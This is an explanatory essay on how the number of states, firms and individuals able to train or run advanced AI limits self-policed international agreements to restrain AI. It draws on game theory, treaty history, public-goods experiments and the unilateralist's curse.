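# How the number of capable actors limits distributed enforcement of AI restraint

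## What distributed enforcement is and who counts as a capable actor

In distributed enforcement, the parties to an agreement police its limits themselves, with no authority above them. Most arms control works this way because there is no world government to restrain a state that cheats. Several recent proposals would apply the same method to artificial intelligence (AI), where its success may depend on how many actors need policing. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a modest number of firms made the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the coolants and spray propellants that thinned the ozone layer, before governments agreed to phase them out. Enforcement would have to cover far more actors if hundreds of organisations can train advanced AI and millions of people can run it.

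AI restraint means an agreed limit on training, releasing or using AI beyond some capability or scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a detailed scheme in which a coalition of states would hold back superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), restrict the research that leads towards it, and verify that members comply. It identifies countries that stay outside the coalition and covert state-backed projects in member countries as threats to the scheme. The members would have to deal with both threats themselves, and the proposal acknowledges that their success is hard to predict.

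*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) as perhaps the closest precedent for limiting AI. START had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union.

### The parts of enforcement

Enforcement needs a rule, a way to detect breaches, a way to identify who committed them, a punishment, and a party willing to impose it. START had a version of each with only two parties, which makes it a convenient baseline.

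The two governments wrote detailed technical requirements into the treaty, so each knew what would count as a violation. The number of governments involved affects the rule mainly through bargaining. A text that a hundred governments can sign will probably be less precise than one that two can, which makes it easier for a violator to argue that it complied.

Detecting breaches takes more work when there are more places where someone could break the rule, and less when each place is more visible. A rack of chips in an ordinary office is easier to hide than a data centre that draws as much power as a city. More participants also bring more intelligence services, suppliers and unhappy employees who might report a breach, so adding participants does not necessarily make breaches harder to detect.

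With only two parties, attribution is nearly automatic, since a missile that one side did not build belongs to the other. It is harder when thousands of people could be responsible. Suppose a modified copy of a published AI model is used in a cyberattack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, researchers are working on methods to infer whether one model descends from another and to plant identifying patterns inside models. Making those patterns survive later modification is still an open problem. Even a perfect method would identify only the parent model, not which of its many users had altered it.

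START let each side withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests in danger. That right also served as a threat, because a side that cheated could expect the other to start building again. In a pact of two, the renewed build-up threatens only the cheat, but in a pact of a hundred it also threatens the 98 members who kept their word. Sanctions aimed at the violator avoid this problem, but they hurt whoever imposes them, so each member has a reason to leave the job to others. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, given the punishments the others would actually carry out, so a penalty that nobody is willing to impose doesn't help enforce it.

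It is easy to confuse the number of parties that do the policing with the number of actors they have to police. The two were the same under START, because its parties policed each other, but in AI they could differ widely. Thirty governments might try to police three hundred companies, or several million people who have a graphics card and never signed an agreement.

### Training a model and running one

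The abilities those people would need depend on how AI models are made. A modern model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring its errors, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. The first stage, pre-training, requires the most computing power and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller and more selective body of material.

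Compute is the usual shorthand for the hardware and calculation all this takes. Training compute is the total calculation used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase over two generations. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date.

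Running a model, also called inference, means computing an output from an input without changing the weights. A single use takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer that keeps its weights private can still sell access over the internet, monitor what customers do, and cut them off. A developer that publishes its weights, creating an open-weight model, gives up this oversight. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can fine-tune away the safeguards against harmful requests.

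### Three populations of capable actors

A capable actor is a state, firm, group or person able to do what the limit forbids. A possessor is a capable actor that has acquired the restricted thing. The forbidden act is fairly clear for nuclear weapons, but for AI it could be training, modifying or running a model, and a different set of people can do each.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple account of how an ability passes from a few actors to many. Let *i* be the money someone spends on training compute. The state of chip technology, *f*ₕ, converts dollars into operations, and the state of training methods, *f*ₐ, converts operations into performance *p*:

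*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve with time. The same performance therefore costs less each year, which the paper calls the access effect, and the same money buys more performance, which it calls the performance effect. If a large investor, a secondary actor with a smaller budget, and an individual all start out unable to reach some capability X, the large investor reaches it first, the secondary actor follows when the price has fallen to its budget, and the individual comes last. Meanwhile, the large investor has moved on to better capabilities. The model is conceptual and its curves don't represent real speeds, but prices can fall steeply. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier of fixed accuracy that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

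The large investors correspond to the actors who can train frontier models. The research group Epoch AI tracks five of them as the largest in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. These firms already train such models, and more actors could. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributed roughly 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, and about 15% to the laboratories of Google and Meta. More than half was therefore left for other purposes, such as cloud services and video and post recommendations. Some owners of that compute could presumably redirect it to a frontier training run. Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs are also a difficult engineering problem and need scarce specialists, so chips alone would not be enough.

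Some actors are behind the frontier but can reproduce a capability some time after it first appears. They can wait for the cost to fall, or they can shorten the wait by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a teacher to copy, so it cannot advance the frontier directly. Any count of these actors needs a date, because almost nobody can match a new frontier model in the week of its release, but many organisations may be able to do so three years later.

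The last and largest group can run or modify published weights, which someone else has already paid to train. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier, though it warned that small models often do better on tests than in real use. Larger open-weight models need more hardware but are closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance on standard tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

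Releasing weights therefore disrupts the order in which actors gain capabilities in Pilz and colleagues' model. Individuals, who come last in that order, need only wait for someone ahead of them to release the weights, not for training to become affordable. A limit on frontier training might bind a few dozen companies and still leave millions of people with any AI models those companies had released before it took effect.

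### Counting models, firms or states

The count also depends on the unit. Epoch AI compiled a list of publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, covering releases up to about mid-2025. It includes 33 models from 12 companies based in four countries (the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia). Meta published the weights of one of these models, Llama 3.1 405B, so no list records how many people can run it.

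Which of these figures matters depends on whether governments control the companies within their borders. If a treaty binds states and each state polices its own firms and people, the treaty's members have four governments to watch. If a government cannot or will not control its companies, the relevant number is closer to twelve. This was much less of a problem with the early nuclear programmes, because states ran them. Companies hold most of the capability in AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

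The number of capable actors also depends on how the limit is defined. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10²⁶ (both are 90% intervals). If the threshold instead covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. These are counts of models, and one company can train several, but the same contrast applies to actors. A fixed limit covers more actors over time, whereas a moving limit keeps the number small by letting everyone behind the frontier train larger models each year. A moving limit therefore offers little protection if the danger lies in a fixed level of capability.

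### Two hypotheses about numbers

The simple hypothesis is that fewer capable actors make enforcement easier. Klyman and Piliero relied on it in September 2024 when they argued that AI is far harder to contain than nuclear weapons because its development spans tens of firms and countries. They recommended that governments concentrate on norms of behaviour instead of trying to contain the technology. Belfield reached nearly the opposite conclusion that same month, arguing that international governance of frontier AI can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

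The two pieces disagree less than they seem to, because they consider different groups of actors. Belfield writes about frontier training, which needs enormous, visible and expensive infrastructure. Klyman and Piliero write about the whole industry and everyone who can download a model one generation old, but they accept that governments can restrict who builds the most advanced models. Belfield says his case would weaken if more compute stopped yielding better models, if developers found it hard to get enough electricity in one place, or if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made giant data centres unnecessary. All three writers assume that the number of capable actors is what matters.

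The main rival view, which has its roots in the study of international politics, is that motives, detectability and substitutes matter more than the number of actors. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) explained cooperation without central authority by three factors: the number of players, the payoffs each side gets from cooperating or cheating, and how heavily the future weighs on present choices. A large group might hold together if every state would rather do without a technology provided that the others do too, but even a group of two might not if one state expects to win everything by cheating. Substitutes also change the payoffs, since a manufacturer with another coolant to sell loses little by giving up CFCs.

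Much of the scholarship comparing nuclear weapons and AI fits the rival hypothesis at least as well as the simple one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. The recurring differences include the intangibility of software, the speed of AI progress, the leading role of private companies, the difficulty of verification, and the lack of any agreement about the risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. Only the role of private companies bears directly on how many actors there are. Klyman and Piliero similarly note that reactors, centrifuges and scientists are hard to move across a border unnoticed. They add that a country can produce nuclear energy without taking the steps unique to bomb-making, whereas an AI system that helps design a drug could also help someone design a neurotoxin.

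Comparing nuclear weapons with AI cannot by itself show whether restraint holds because few actors are capable or because their facilities are easy to see. Both depend on how much money, equipment, skill and time it takes to become capable. A technology that requires a lot of these has few capable actors and usually needs large, visible facilities, so either could explain the restraint. Telling the explanations apart requires cases where the number of actors and their visibility vary separately, such as a weapon that many states could build but few could build in secret, or a chemical with few producers at first and many hidden ones later.

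## Why mutual punishment weakens as the group grows

Game theorists can separate the effect of group size from the effect of visibility by assuming that everyone sees every violation. In some of these models, large groups still struggle to cooperate because punishing a violator means giving up more in a large group than in a small one.

### Olson's conjecture and the folk theorems

The classic argument that large groups are less likely to act on a shared interest comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson expected rational, self-interested people to leave the work of advancing a shared interest to others unless the group "is quite small", or someone coerces its members or rewards them individually for helping. Each member bears the full burden of its own contribution but gets only a small part of the resulting benefit. It also benefits from everyone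 else's contributions whether or not it helps, so it has an incentive to free ride.

Olson expected small groups to achieve something, though usually less than would be best for them. He also noticed that their smaller members tend to exploit the larger ones, who have more at stake and contribute a disproportionate share.

The folk theorems, a set of results in game theory, appear to contradict him. They apply to players who meet repeatedly with no fixed end. If the players care enough about the future, the threat of later retaliation can sustain full cooperation among any number of them, so two hundred states could keep a pact as easily as two.

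In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), the economist Scott Barrett offered a way to reconcile these views. Under the folk theorems, a threat is credible if no single player would gain by refusing to carry it out. But governments can meet after a violation and agree to let it pass. Barrett therefore also required that the punishers, as a group, prefer punishing to forgiving.

### Two ways to punish a defector

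Barrett's model has *N* identical countries that choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. For AI, cooperating would mean observing the agreed limit and defecting would mean breaking it. If *z* countries cooperate, the payoffs are:

Each defector: *bz*

Each cooperator: −*c* + *dz*

Cooperating costs a country *c*. Each country that cooperates provides a benefit of *d* to every cooperator, including itself, and *b* to every defector. Barrett assumes that *c* > *d* ≥ *b* > 0, so a country that cooperated alone would lose *c* − *d*. He also restricts the values so that each country always does better by defecting, while the countries' combined payoff rises with each one that cooperates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because every country has a reason to defect even though they all prefer universal cooperation to universal defection.

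Suppose there are five countries, with *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4. If they all cooperate, each gets −4 + (3 × 5) = 11. A country that defects while the other four cooperate gets 3 × 4 = 12. If all five defect, each gets 0.

One possible agreement uses a strategy called Grim, in which everyone cooperates until somebody defects and then everyone defects forever. A defector would get 12 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 11 in every round, so a patient country would not defect. No country would want to abandon the punishment by itself either, since cooperating alone would give it −4 + 3 = −1 instead of zero. This reasoning works for a group of any size, as the folk theorems predict.

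The weakness appears after someone has defected. The five countries now face zero in every future round, although they could return to 11 each by cooperating again. They would all gain by meeting and agreeing to do so, and a country that foresees this has little reason to fear the punishment. Governments do reopen agreements. Barrett (2000) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, renegotiated it several times in about a decade.

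Getting-Even is a more forgiving strategy. A country cooperates unless it has defected less often than at least one other country. If one country defects once, the others all defect in the next round while the violator cooperates to make amends. Then every country cooperates again. During the punishment, the violator gets −*c* + *d*, which is a loss, and each punisher gets *b*, because only one country is cooperating.

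### Why large groups prefer to forgive

The punishers can take *b* for that round or forgive the violation and go straight back to full cooperation, which gives them −*c* + *dN*. They will punish only if

*b* ≥ −*c* + *dN*

which rearranges to

*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*

In the group of five, each injured country gets 3 from punishing and 11 from forgiving, so it forgives. With only two countries, forgiving would give the injured country −4 + 6 = 2, so it would punish and get 3. With three, forgiving gives 5, which is more than punishing does. The largest group that can sustain full cooperation with these payoffs is therefore two.

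Each additional member increases the sacrifice that punishing requires, while the gain stays at *b* because it comes from the violator alone. The sacrifice grows because the punishers temporarily give up the benefits of each other's cooperation as well as the violator's.

Barrett shows that it does not help to have only a few countries punish while the rest keep cooperating. The rest would lose the benefits they had been getting from the punishers, so they would rather forgive. Even if the punishers compensated them, the innocent countries would do best as a group when either all of them punished or none did, which leads back to the same limit.

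The limit depends heavily on the payoffs, so on this account no fixed number of countries counts as "small". With *b* = 2, *d* = 3 and *c* = 10, at most four countries can sustain full cooperation, but these payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma only in groups of six or seven, so every group facing the dilemma is too large for full cooperation. With *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 149, the limit is 150 countries, close to the number that existed in the mid-1980s.

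Cooperation achieves little in the 150-country case. Each country gives up 149 to receive 150, for a net gain of 1 each and 150 in total. With the payoffs from the first example, full cooperation among 150 countries would give each a net gain of 446, or 66,900 in total, but no more than two countries could sustain cooperation.

This follows from the inequality. Each member's net gain from full cooperation is −*c* + *dN*, and the agreement holds only if that gain is no greater than *b*. So no country can gain more from the agreement than a defector gains from one other country's cooperation, however many countries join. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing agreement can unite all the world's countries only when they have little to gain from it.

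"Little to gain" means little beyond what countries would achieve without an agreement. Even a very serious problem can leave little to gain if most countries would deal with it anyway. Barrett thinks this happened with CFCs, because the benefits of a ban were so large that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted.

### When nobody cheats but few countries sign

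Some scholars of international law doubt that treaties depend on punishment. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep their agreements mainly because they accept a norm that treaties are binding. They observed that treaties seldom authorise sanctions and that governments seldom use those that exist. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states comply so well because they avoid treaties that would require them to do much.

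Barrett responded by assuming the norm holds and working out how much it would achieve. In his treaty game, countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together whether to cooperate, and they always keep their word. The countries that did not sign make their own choices last.

With the same five countries, *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4, a lone signatory would get −1, so it would not cooperate. Two signatories would get −4 + 6 = 2 each, so they cooperate, and the three countries outside get 6 each without cooperating. An outsider that joined would get only −4 + 9 = 5, so it stays out. If one signatory left, the other would stop cooperating and both would get zero, so neither leaves. The result is two signatories and three free riders, with a combined payoff of 22, compared with 55 if all five had cooperated.

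Perfect compliance thus does not bring in the other three. When *b* = *d*, the largest group that can cooperate fully is the same size as in the repeated game, where countries are free to cheat. This is because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left the treaty, so a punishment credible and severe enough to stop countries from leaving will also stop them from cheating.

The record of environmental treaties gives Barrett and Downs's group some support. *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* (Finus 2004) reports that 186 countries had joined the United Nations climate convention, which set no specific limits on emissions, but only 38 had originally accepted such limits under the Kyoto Protocol. The convention on air pollution across borders had 48 parties, and its 1985 protocol on sulphur had 22. The few studies that had measured the effects of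 such treaties suggested that countries were cutting pollution about as much as they would have out of self-interest.

Finus also describes worse compliance than either side of the debate does. Observers counted more than 300 breaches a year of the convention on trade in endangered species, and all the important parties to the whaling convention broke it. A norm of keeping treaties may exist, but it is too weak to rely on when a breach is profitable.

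### Unequal countries, rising costs and closed clubs

The countries in Barrett's model are identical, but real countries differ. If one country is so large that it gains more from its own restraint than it loses, it will restrain itself whatever the others do. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". More often, a few large countries might gain by acting together even though none would act alone.

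The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to the smallest coalition whose members profit from cooperating even if everyone else defects. The political scientist Duncan Snidal later used the idea to argue that a handful of powerful states could provide international public goods without a single dominant power. In Barrett's treaty game, such a coalition must have more than *c*/*d* members, so two countries were enough in the example.

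The total number of countries matters much less if a coalition like this exists. If three countries out of a hundred cause nine-tenths of a problem, those three can solve most of it while the other 97 free ride. But the coalition gives little protection if one outsider can cause the whole harm by itself. Its restraint can also push the harmful activity elsewhere. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes how this happens with greenhouse gases. When some countries cut emissions, industries that burn a lot of fuel gain an advantage in countries that do not cut theirs, and emissions there rise.

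Barrett's model also simplifies by using straight-line payoffs. A country gives up the same amount by cooperating however much the group is doing, and each extra cooperator adds the same benefit. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, studied groups that compete for a prize and whose members find each additional hour or dollar harder to give up than the last. If that difficulty rises fast enough, larger groups win more often, even when members have to divide the prize, because many small contributions are easier to make than a few large ones.

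This helps with the parts of enforcement that countries support with money or effort, such as paying inspectors or sharing intelligence. It does not answer Barrett's objection, because Esteban and Ray's groups do not have to decide whether to punish one of their own members. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) do study repeated cooperation, in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*. They find that adding members strengthens the temptation to free ride but also creates an opposing incentive to cooperate, so larger groups are not always worse at cooperating, even in theory.

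Barrett's most important assumption is probably that nobody can be excluded from the benefits. A country that does nothing about climate change still enjoys whatever the others achieve. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, can deny outsiders the low tariffs they give each other. They can also retaliate against one member without ending cooperation among the rest.

Barrett's example is a dispute over tariffs that the United States imposed on imported steel in 2002. The WTO found that the tariffs broke its rules. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, which had been closely contested in the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. Neither side considered leaving the WTO, because membership was worth too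 much.

In a club like this, more members can make enforcement stronger, since a country that stays outside loses access to more partners. Barrett notes that restricting trade with outsiders can give every country a reason to join once enough others have. Governments will not always carry out such costly restrictions, but the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible, mainly because its members feared that production would move to countries outside it.

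### Groups of four and forty in the laboratory

Experiments with people offer some evidence on whether punishing individuals works better in large groups than withdrawing cooperation. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (2019) notes that two people can reach stable cooperation by responding to each other's behaviour, but that cooperation among three or more declines over time because a person who stops contributing also hurts the other contributors. Experimenters can remove this problem by letting players fine one another individually.

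*Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* (Xu, Cadsby and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 560 students at Zhejiang University in China, who played in groups of 4 or 40. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally among the group. The students played ten rounds in which they could only contribute and ten in which they could also punish. Half the groups started with each version. Each token a student spent on punishment took three from the person punished.

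Enlarging a group can also change the rewards for contributing, so the study included two kinds of 40-person group. In one, each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member, as in the groups of four. In the other, the total return on each token stayed at 1.6 tokens, so each member received 0.04. The table averages the results for the two playing orders.

| | 4 people, return of 0.4 each | 40 people, return of 0.4 each | 40 people, return of 0.04 each |
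|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution without punishment, out of 200 tokens | 71 | 97 | 24 |
| Contribution with punishment, out of 200 tokens | 125 | 151 | 59 |
| Tokens spent on punishment per person | 8 | 30 | 9 |
| Share of low contributors who were punished | 57% | 61% | 21% |

In the large groups with the low return, four out of five low contributors escaped punishment in a typical round. Low contributors are people who gave ten tokens or fewer and were not among the highest contributors in that round. Members spent about as much on punishment as people in the groups of four, but they could not coordinate it, so some low contributors probably received several fines while others received none. By the last round, there was only weak evidence that punishment still raised contributions in these groups.

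The large groups with the high return did as well as the groups of four, apparently because their members spent more than three times as many tokens on punishment. But one yuan was worth 150 tokens in these large groups and 21 in the groups of four, so their members spent only about half as much real money on punishment. They may have been willing to punish partly because it was cheaper. There were also only six of these large groups.

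In *Punishing free-riders*, Carpenter (2006) varied how much players could see and whom they could punish. He put 735 participants into groups of 5 or 10 and let them punish everyone else, half of the others, only one other person, or nobody. The groups of ten contributed at least as much as the groups of five. When members could punish everyone or half of the others, contributions in the larger groups rose to nearly 100% by the end. When they could punish only one person, contributions were no higher than with no punishment.

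Individuals spent somewhat less on punishment in Carpenter's larger groups, just as bystanders do less when they expect someone else to step in, but more people were available to punish. According to Xu and colleagues, the economist Marco Casari criticized Carpenter's design because the same payment bought a heavier fine in the larger groups, which could have encouraged people to punish.

*Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger online experiment, with 1,132 participants, that found no simple relationship between group size and cooperation. About 77% of people cooperated in groups of 4, 69% in groups of 20 and 73% in groups of 40. The possibility of punishment raised cooperation overall. There was no statistically significant difference in its effect between group sizes, though the estimate leaned towards a weaker effect in groups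 of 40 than in groups of 4. Each person played only once, so the experiment could not show whether punishment would keep working over time.

These results count against a strong version of Olson's claim. People in groups of 40 can keep one another contributing if they can see who isn't contributing, fine that person without hurting anyone else, and gain enough from cooperation to make the effort worthwhile. States often lack such an easy way to punish only the offender, and a government deciding whether to impose sanctions has more to consider than a student deciding whether to spend tokens on a fine.

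### Fisheries with a government behind them

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found similar successes outside the laboratory. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems whose users made their own rules, watched one another and fined people who took too much. Some of the irrigation communities had thousands of members. Her cases are hard to reconcile with what scholars came to call Olson's "zero contribution thesis", the prediction that no self-interested person will contribute to a public good in a large group without coercion or a private reward.

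Barrett replies that local groups of this kind, unlike states, have at least the possibility that a higher authority will step in. In one of Ostrom's cases, the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, a cooperative drew up the rules for sharing the fishing grounds. National legislation had already given such cooperatives authority over these matters. Fishermen who break the rules may never meet a government official, but the others can appeal to one.

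This reply limits what Ostrom's cases can prove about treaties, but they still show that size alone does not prevent a group from policing itself, especially when its members can easily see what the others are doing. Barrett makes a similar distinction for companies. Where the law allows firms to cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court can enforce, so their agreement need not be self-enforcing. He therefore applies his limit on *N* only to states. In an AI treaty that left each government to regulate its own companies, *N* would count only the governments.

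### What the payoffs might be for AI

The very large AI models listed in Section 1 came from companies in four countries. Suppose these four countries are considering a limit on frontier training. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Say each state's restraint reduces the danger to all four by an amount worth 3 to each of them, so that *b* = *d* = 3. The remaining parameter, *c*, is what a state gives up in economic growth and military power by restraining its own developers.

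| Cost of restraint to each state (*c*) | Result among the four states |
|---|---|
| Below 3 | Each state restrains itself without an agreement |
| Between 3 and 9 | All four would gain from full restraint, but they would forgive a violator, so at most two or three restrain themselves |
| Between 9 and 12 | Full restraint is self-enforcing, but each state gains 3 or less |
| Above 12 | Full restraint costs more than it is worth |

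The four states would gain most from an agreement in the second row, but the agreement does not hold there. If each state gives up 8 by restraining itself, for example, full cooperation leaves it with a net gain of 4. If the three injured states punish a violator by resuming development, each gets only 3 for that round, so they would rather forgive. If only two states were capable of frontier training, a pact between them would hold whenever it was worth making.

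Governments would probably disagree about which row they were in. A government that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic would value each state's restraint highly, perhaps enough to act alone, while one that expects AI to decide the next war would expect to lose a great deal by holding back. The four are also very unequal. The United States and China might form a minimal coalition, because a limit that bound both would cover most frontier training.

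AI may also violate the assumption that a defector benefits no more from others' restraint than a cooperator does. In a race, every rival that stops gives the remaining developer a larger lead, so *b* could be greater than *d*. Getting-Even would then fail for a different reason, because a state would do better to skip the punishment and take its own turn to defect later, while the others restrained themselves.

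Each additional state's restraint may not add the same benefit, since restraint by three states could do little good if a fourth could cause a catastrophe alone.

The result also depends on how states would punish a violator. If their only threat is to resume training, they endanger themselves along with the violator, as in Barrett's model. Withholding advanced chips would be closer to the European tariffs on Florida citrus. The violator would bear most of the damage, and the other states could keep restraining themselves while punishing it, although their chip companies would lose a customer.

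## When a single defector is enough to cause the harm

Barrett's limit on self-enforcing agreements assumes that each country's restraint adds the same benefit. Pollution works roughly like that. If a hundred equal polluters agree to stop and three cheat, 97% of the pollution still stops, so the others can tolerate the cheating for a while and decide later whether to punish it. But one laboratory could start an engineered pandemic even if every other laboratory kept to the rules.

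When one violation can cause the whole harm, there must be no violations at all, which is much harder to achieve in a large group. A larger group does not in itself mean more harm from cheating when each violation adds only a share of the total. Suppose the members of a group do equal shares of a harmful activity, and each has a 1% chance of cheating on a ban. The expected harm is 1% of the original total whether the group has 9 members or 300. The harm is also more predictable in the larger group, because one cheat among 300 causes a third of a percent of the original harm, compared with 11% for one among nine.

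### The lowest dike on the island

The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this problem in 1983 with a low-lying island called Anarchia. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells the story. Each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. If *g*ᵢ is the height of resident *i*'s dike, the protection everyone gets is

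*G* = min(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ)

Free riding is less of a problem here than in Barrett's model. In a two-player version of this case that Brooks reproduces, contributing costs 1, and each player receives 2 only if both contribute. A player who leaves the work to the other gains nothing, because then neither is protected. Each will contribute if they trust the other to do the same.

That trust is harder to justify in a larger group. If the benefit of 2 arrives only when everyone contributes, contributing is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will. In a group of nine equally reliable people, each must then be at least 92% likely to contribute, and in a group of 300, at least 99.8% likely.

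The island differs from AI in two ways. First, a resident who neglects a dike only saves some work, whereas a developer who breaks a limit might gain a lead over every rival. Second, Brooks points out that a worried resident could build an inner dike along the boundary with a careless neighbour. If two people share a square island equally, each needs two side-lengths of dike to protect their own coast, or three to enclose their half and be protected whatever the neighbour does.

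### The chance that nobody defects

Suppose *n* actors could each cause the harm alone, and each has the same chance *p* of doing so in a given period. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one defection is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To keep the total risk at or below some level *R*, each actor's chance can be no higher than 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*n*).

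| Number of actors | Total risk if each has a 1% chance of defecting | Highest chance per actor that keeps total risk at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 26% | 0.35% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.035% |

Each of the 300 actors must be about 33 times less likely to defect than each of the nine. Enforcement can provide some of this reduction, since *p* is the chance that an actor tries to cause the harm multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it. If every actor has a 10% chance of trying, the enforcers must stop about 88% of attempts in the group of nine and 99.65% in the group of 300.

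The risk of a defection grows over time, just as it grows with the number of actors. If nine actors each have a 1% chance of defecting every year, the chance that at least one defects within ten years is about 60%, the same as for 90 actors in one year.

Real actors also differ in how likely they are to defect. If eight actors each have a 0.1% chance of defecting and a ninth has a 20% chance, the risk that at least one defects is about 21%. With 200 actors at 0.1% each, the risk is about 18%. The number of capable actors can therefore be a poor guide to the risk if one of them is much more likely to defect than the rest.

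### When the same crisis tempts everyone

The assumption that actors defect independently is too strong, because the same events can push many of them to defect. Governments might all reconsider a limit on AI if a war began, or if a rumour spread that one of them was secretly training a forbidden model.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of such a crisis. If it happens, each actor has a 20% chance of defecting, and otherwise nobody defects. Each actor's overall chance of defecting is still 1%, but the total risk is now about 4% with nine actors and about 5% with 30 or 300. It can't exceed 5%, the chance of the crisis itself.

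However, if the crisis strikes a group of 300, about 60 members defect at once, and the others have to punish all of them. The number of actors also matters again if each has even a small chance of defecting for reasons of its own. Adding an independent chance of 0.1% per actor raises the total risk to 5% with nine actors and 30% with 300.

Both calculations assume that an actor's chance of defecting does not depend on the size of the group. But in a larger group, each member has more reason to suspect that someone else will defect, and may decide to defect first.

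### Good intentions and noisy judgments

An actor can cause a catastrophe while trying to do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who all want to benefit everyone, and any of whom can carry out an initiative alone. Each agent's estimate of the initiative's value is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. When the true value is negative, the harm occurs if even one agent's error is large enough to make its estimate positive.

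In one of the paper's examples, the errors in agents' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value, *V*\*, is −1. A single agent mistakenly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four agents, 79% with nine and over 99% with 30. No agent is biased, and the average estimate becomes more accurate as the group grows, but the most optimistic agent acts on its own estimate rather than the average.

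Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Another example is the publication of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism. Probably only four governments knew it until the late 1970s, when staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A developer deciding whether to publish a powerful model's weights is in a similar position, since it can act alone and nobody can undo the release.

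The curse also applies when any member can block something good, such as a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. A larger group is more likely to include a government that wrongly judges the treaty harmful.

An agent can reduce the problem by asking what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of the model, the best rule is to act only if the estimate exceeds 0.54 with two agents, or 1 with four. Agents can also agree to follow a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. Participants at the resulting conference, held at Asilomar in February 1975, agreed on guidelines for resuming it.

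National laws can stop individuals from acting on their own judgment, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that such laws may only shift the problem from individuals to governments. If each government decides for itself, the one most optimistic about an initiative is the most likely to permit it.

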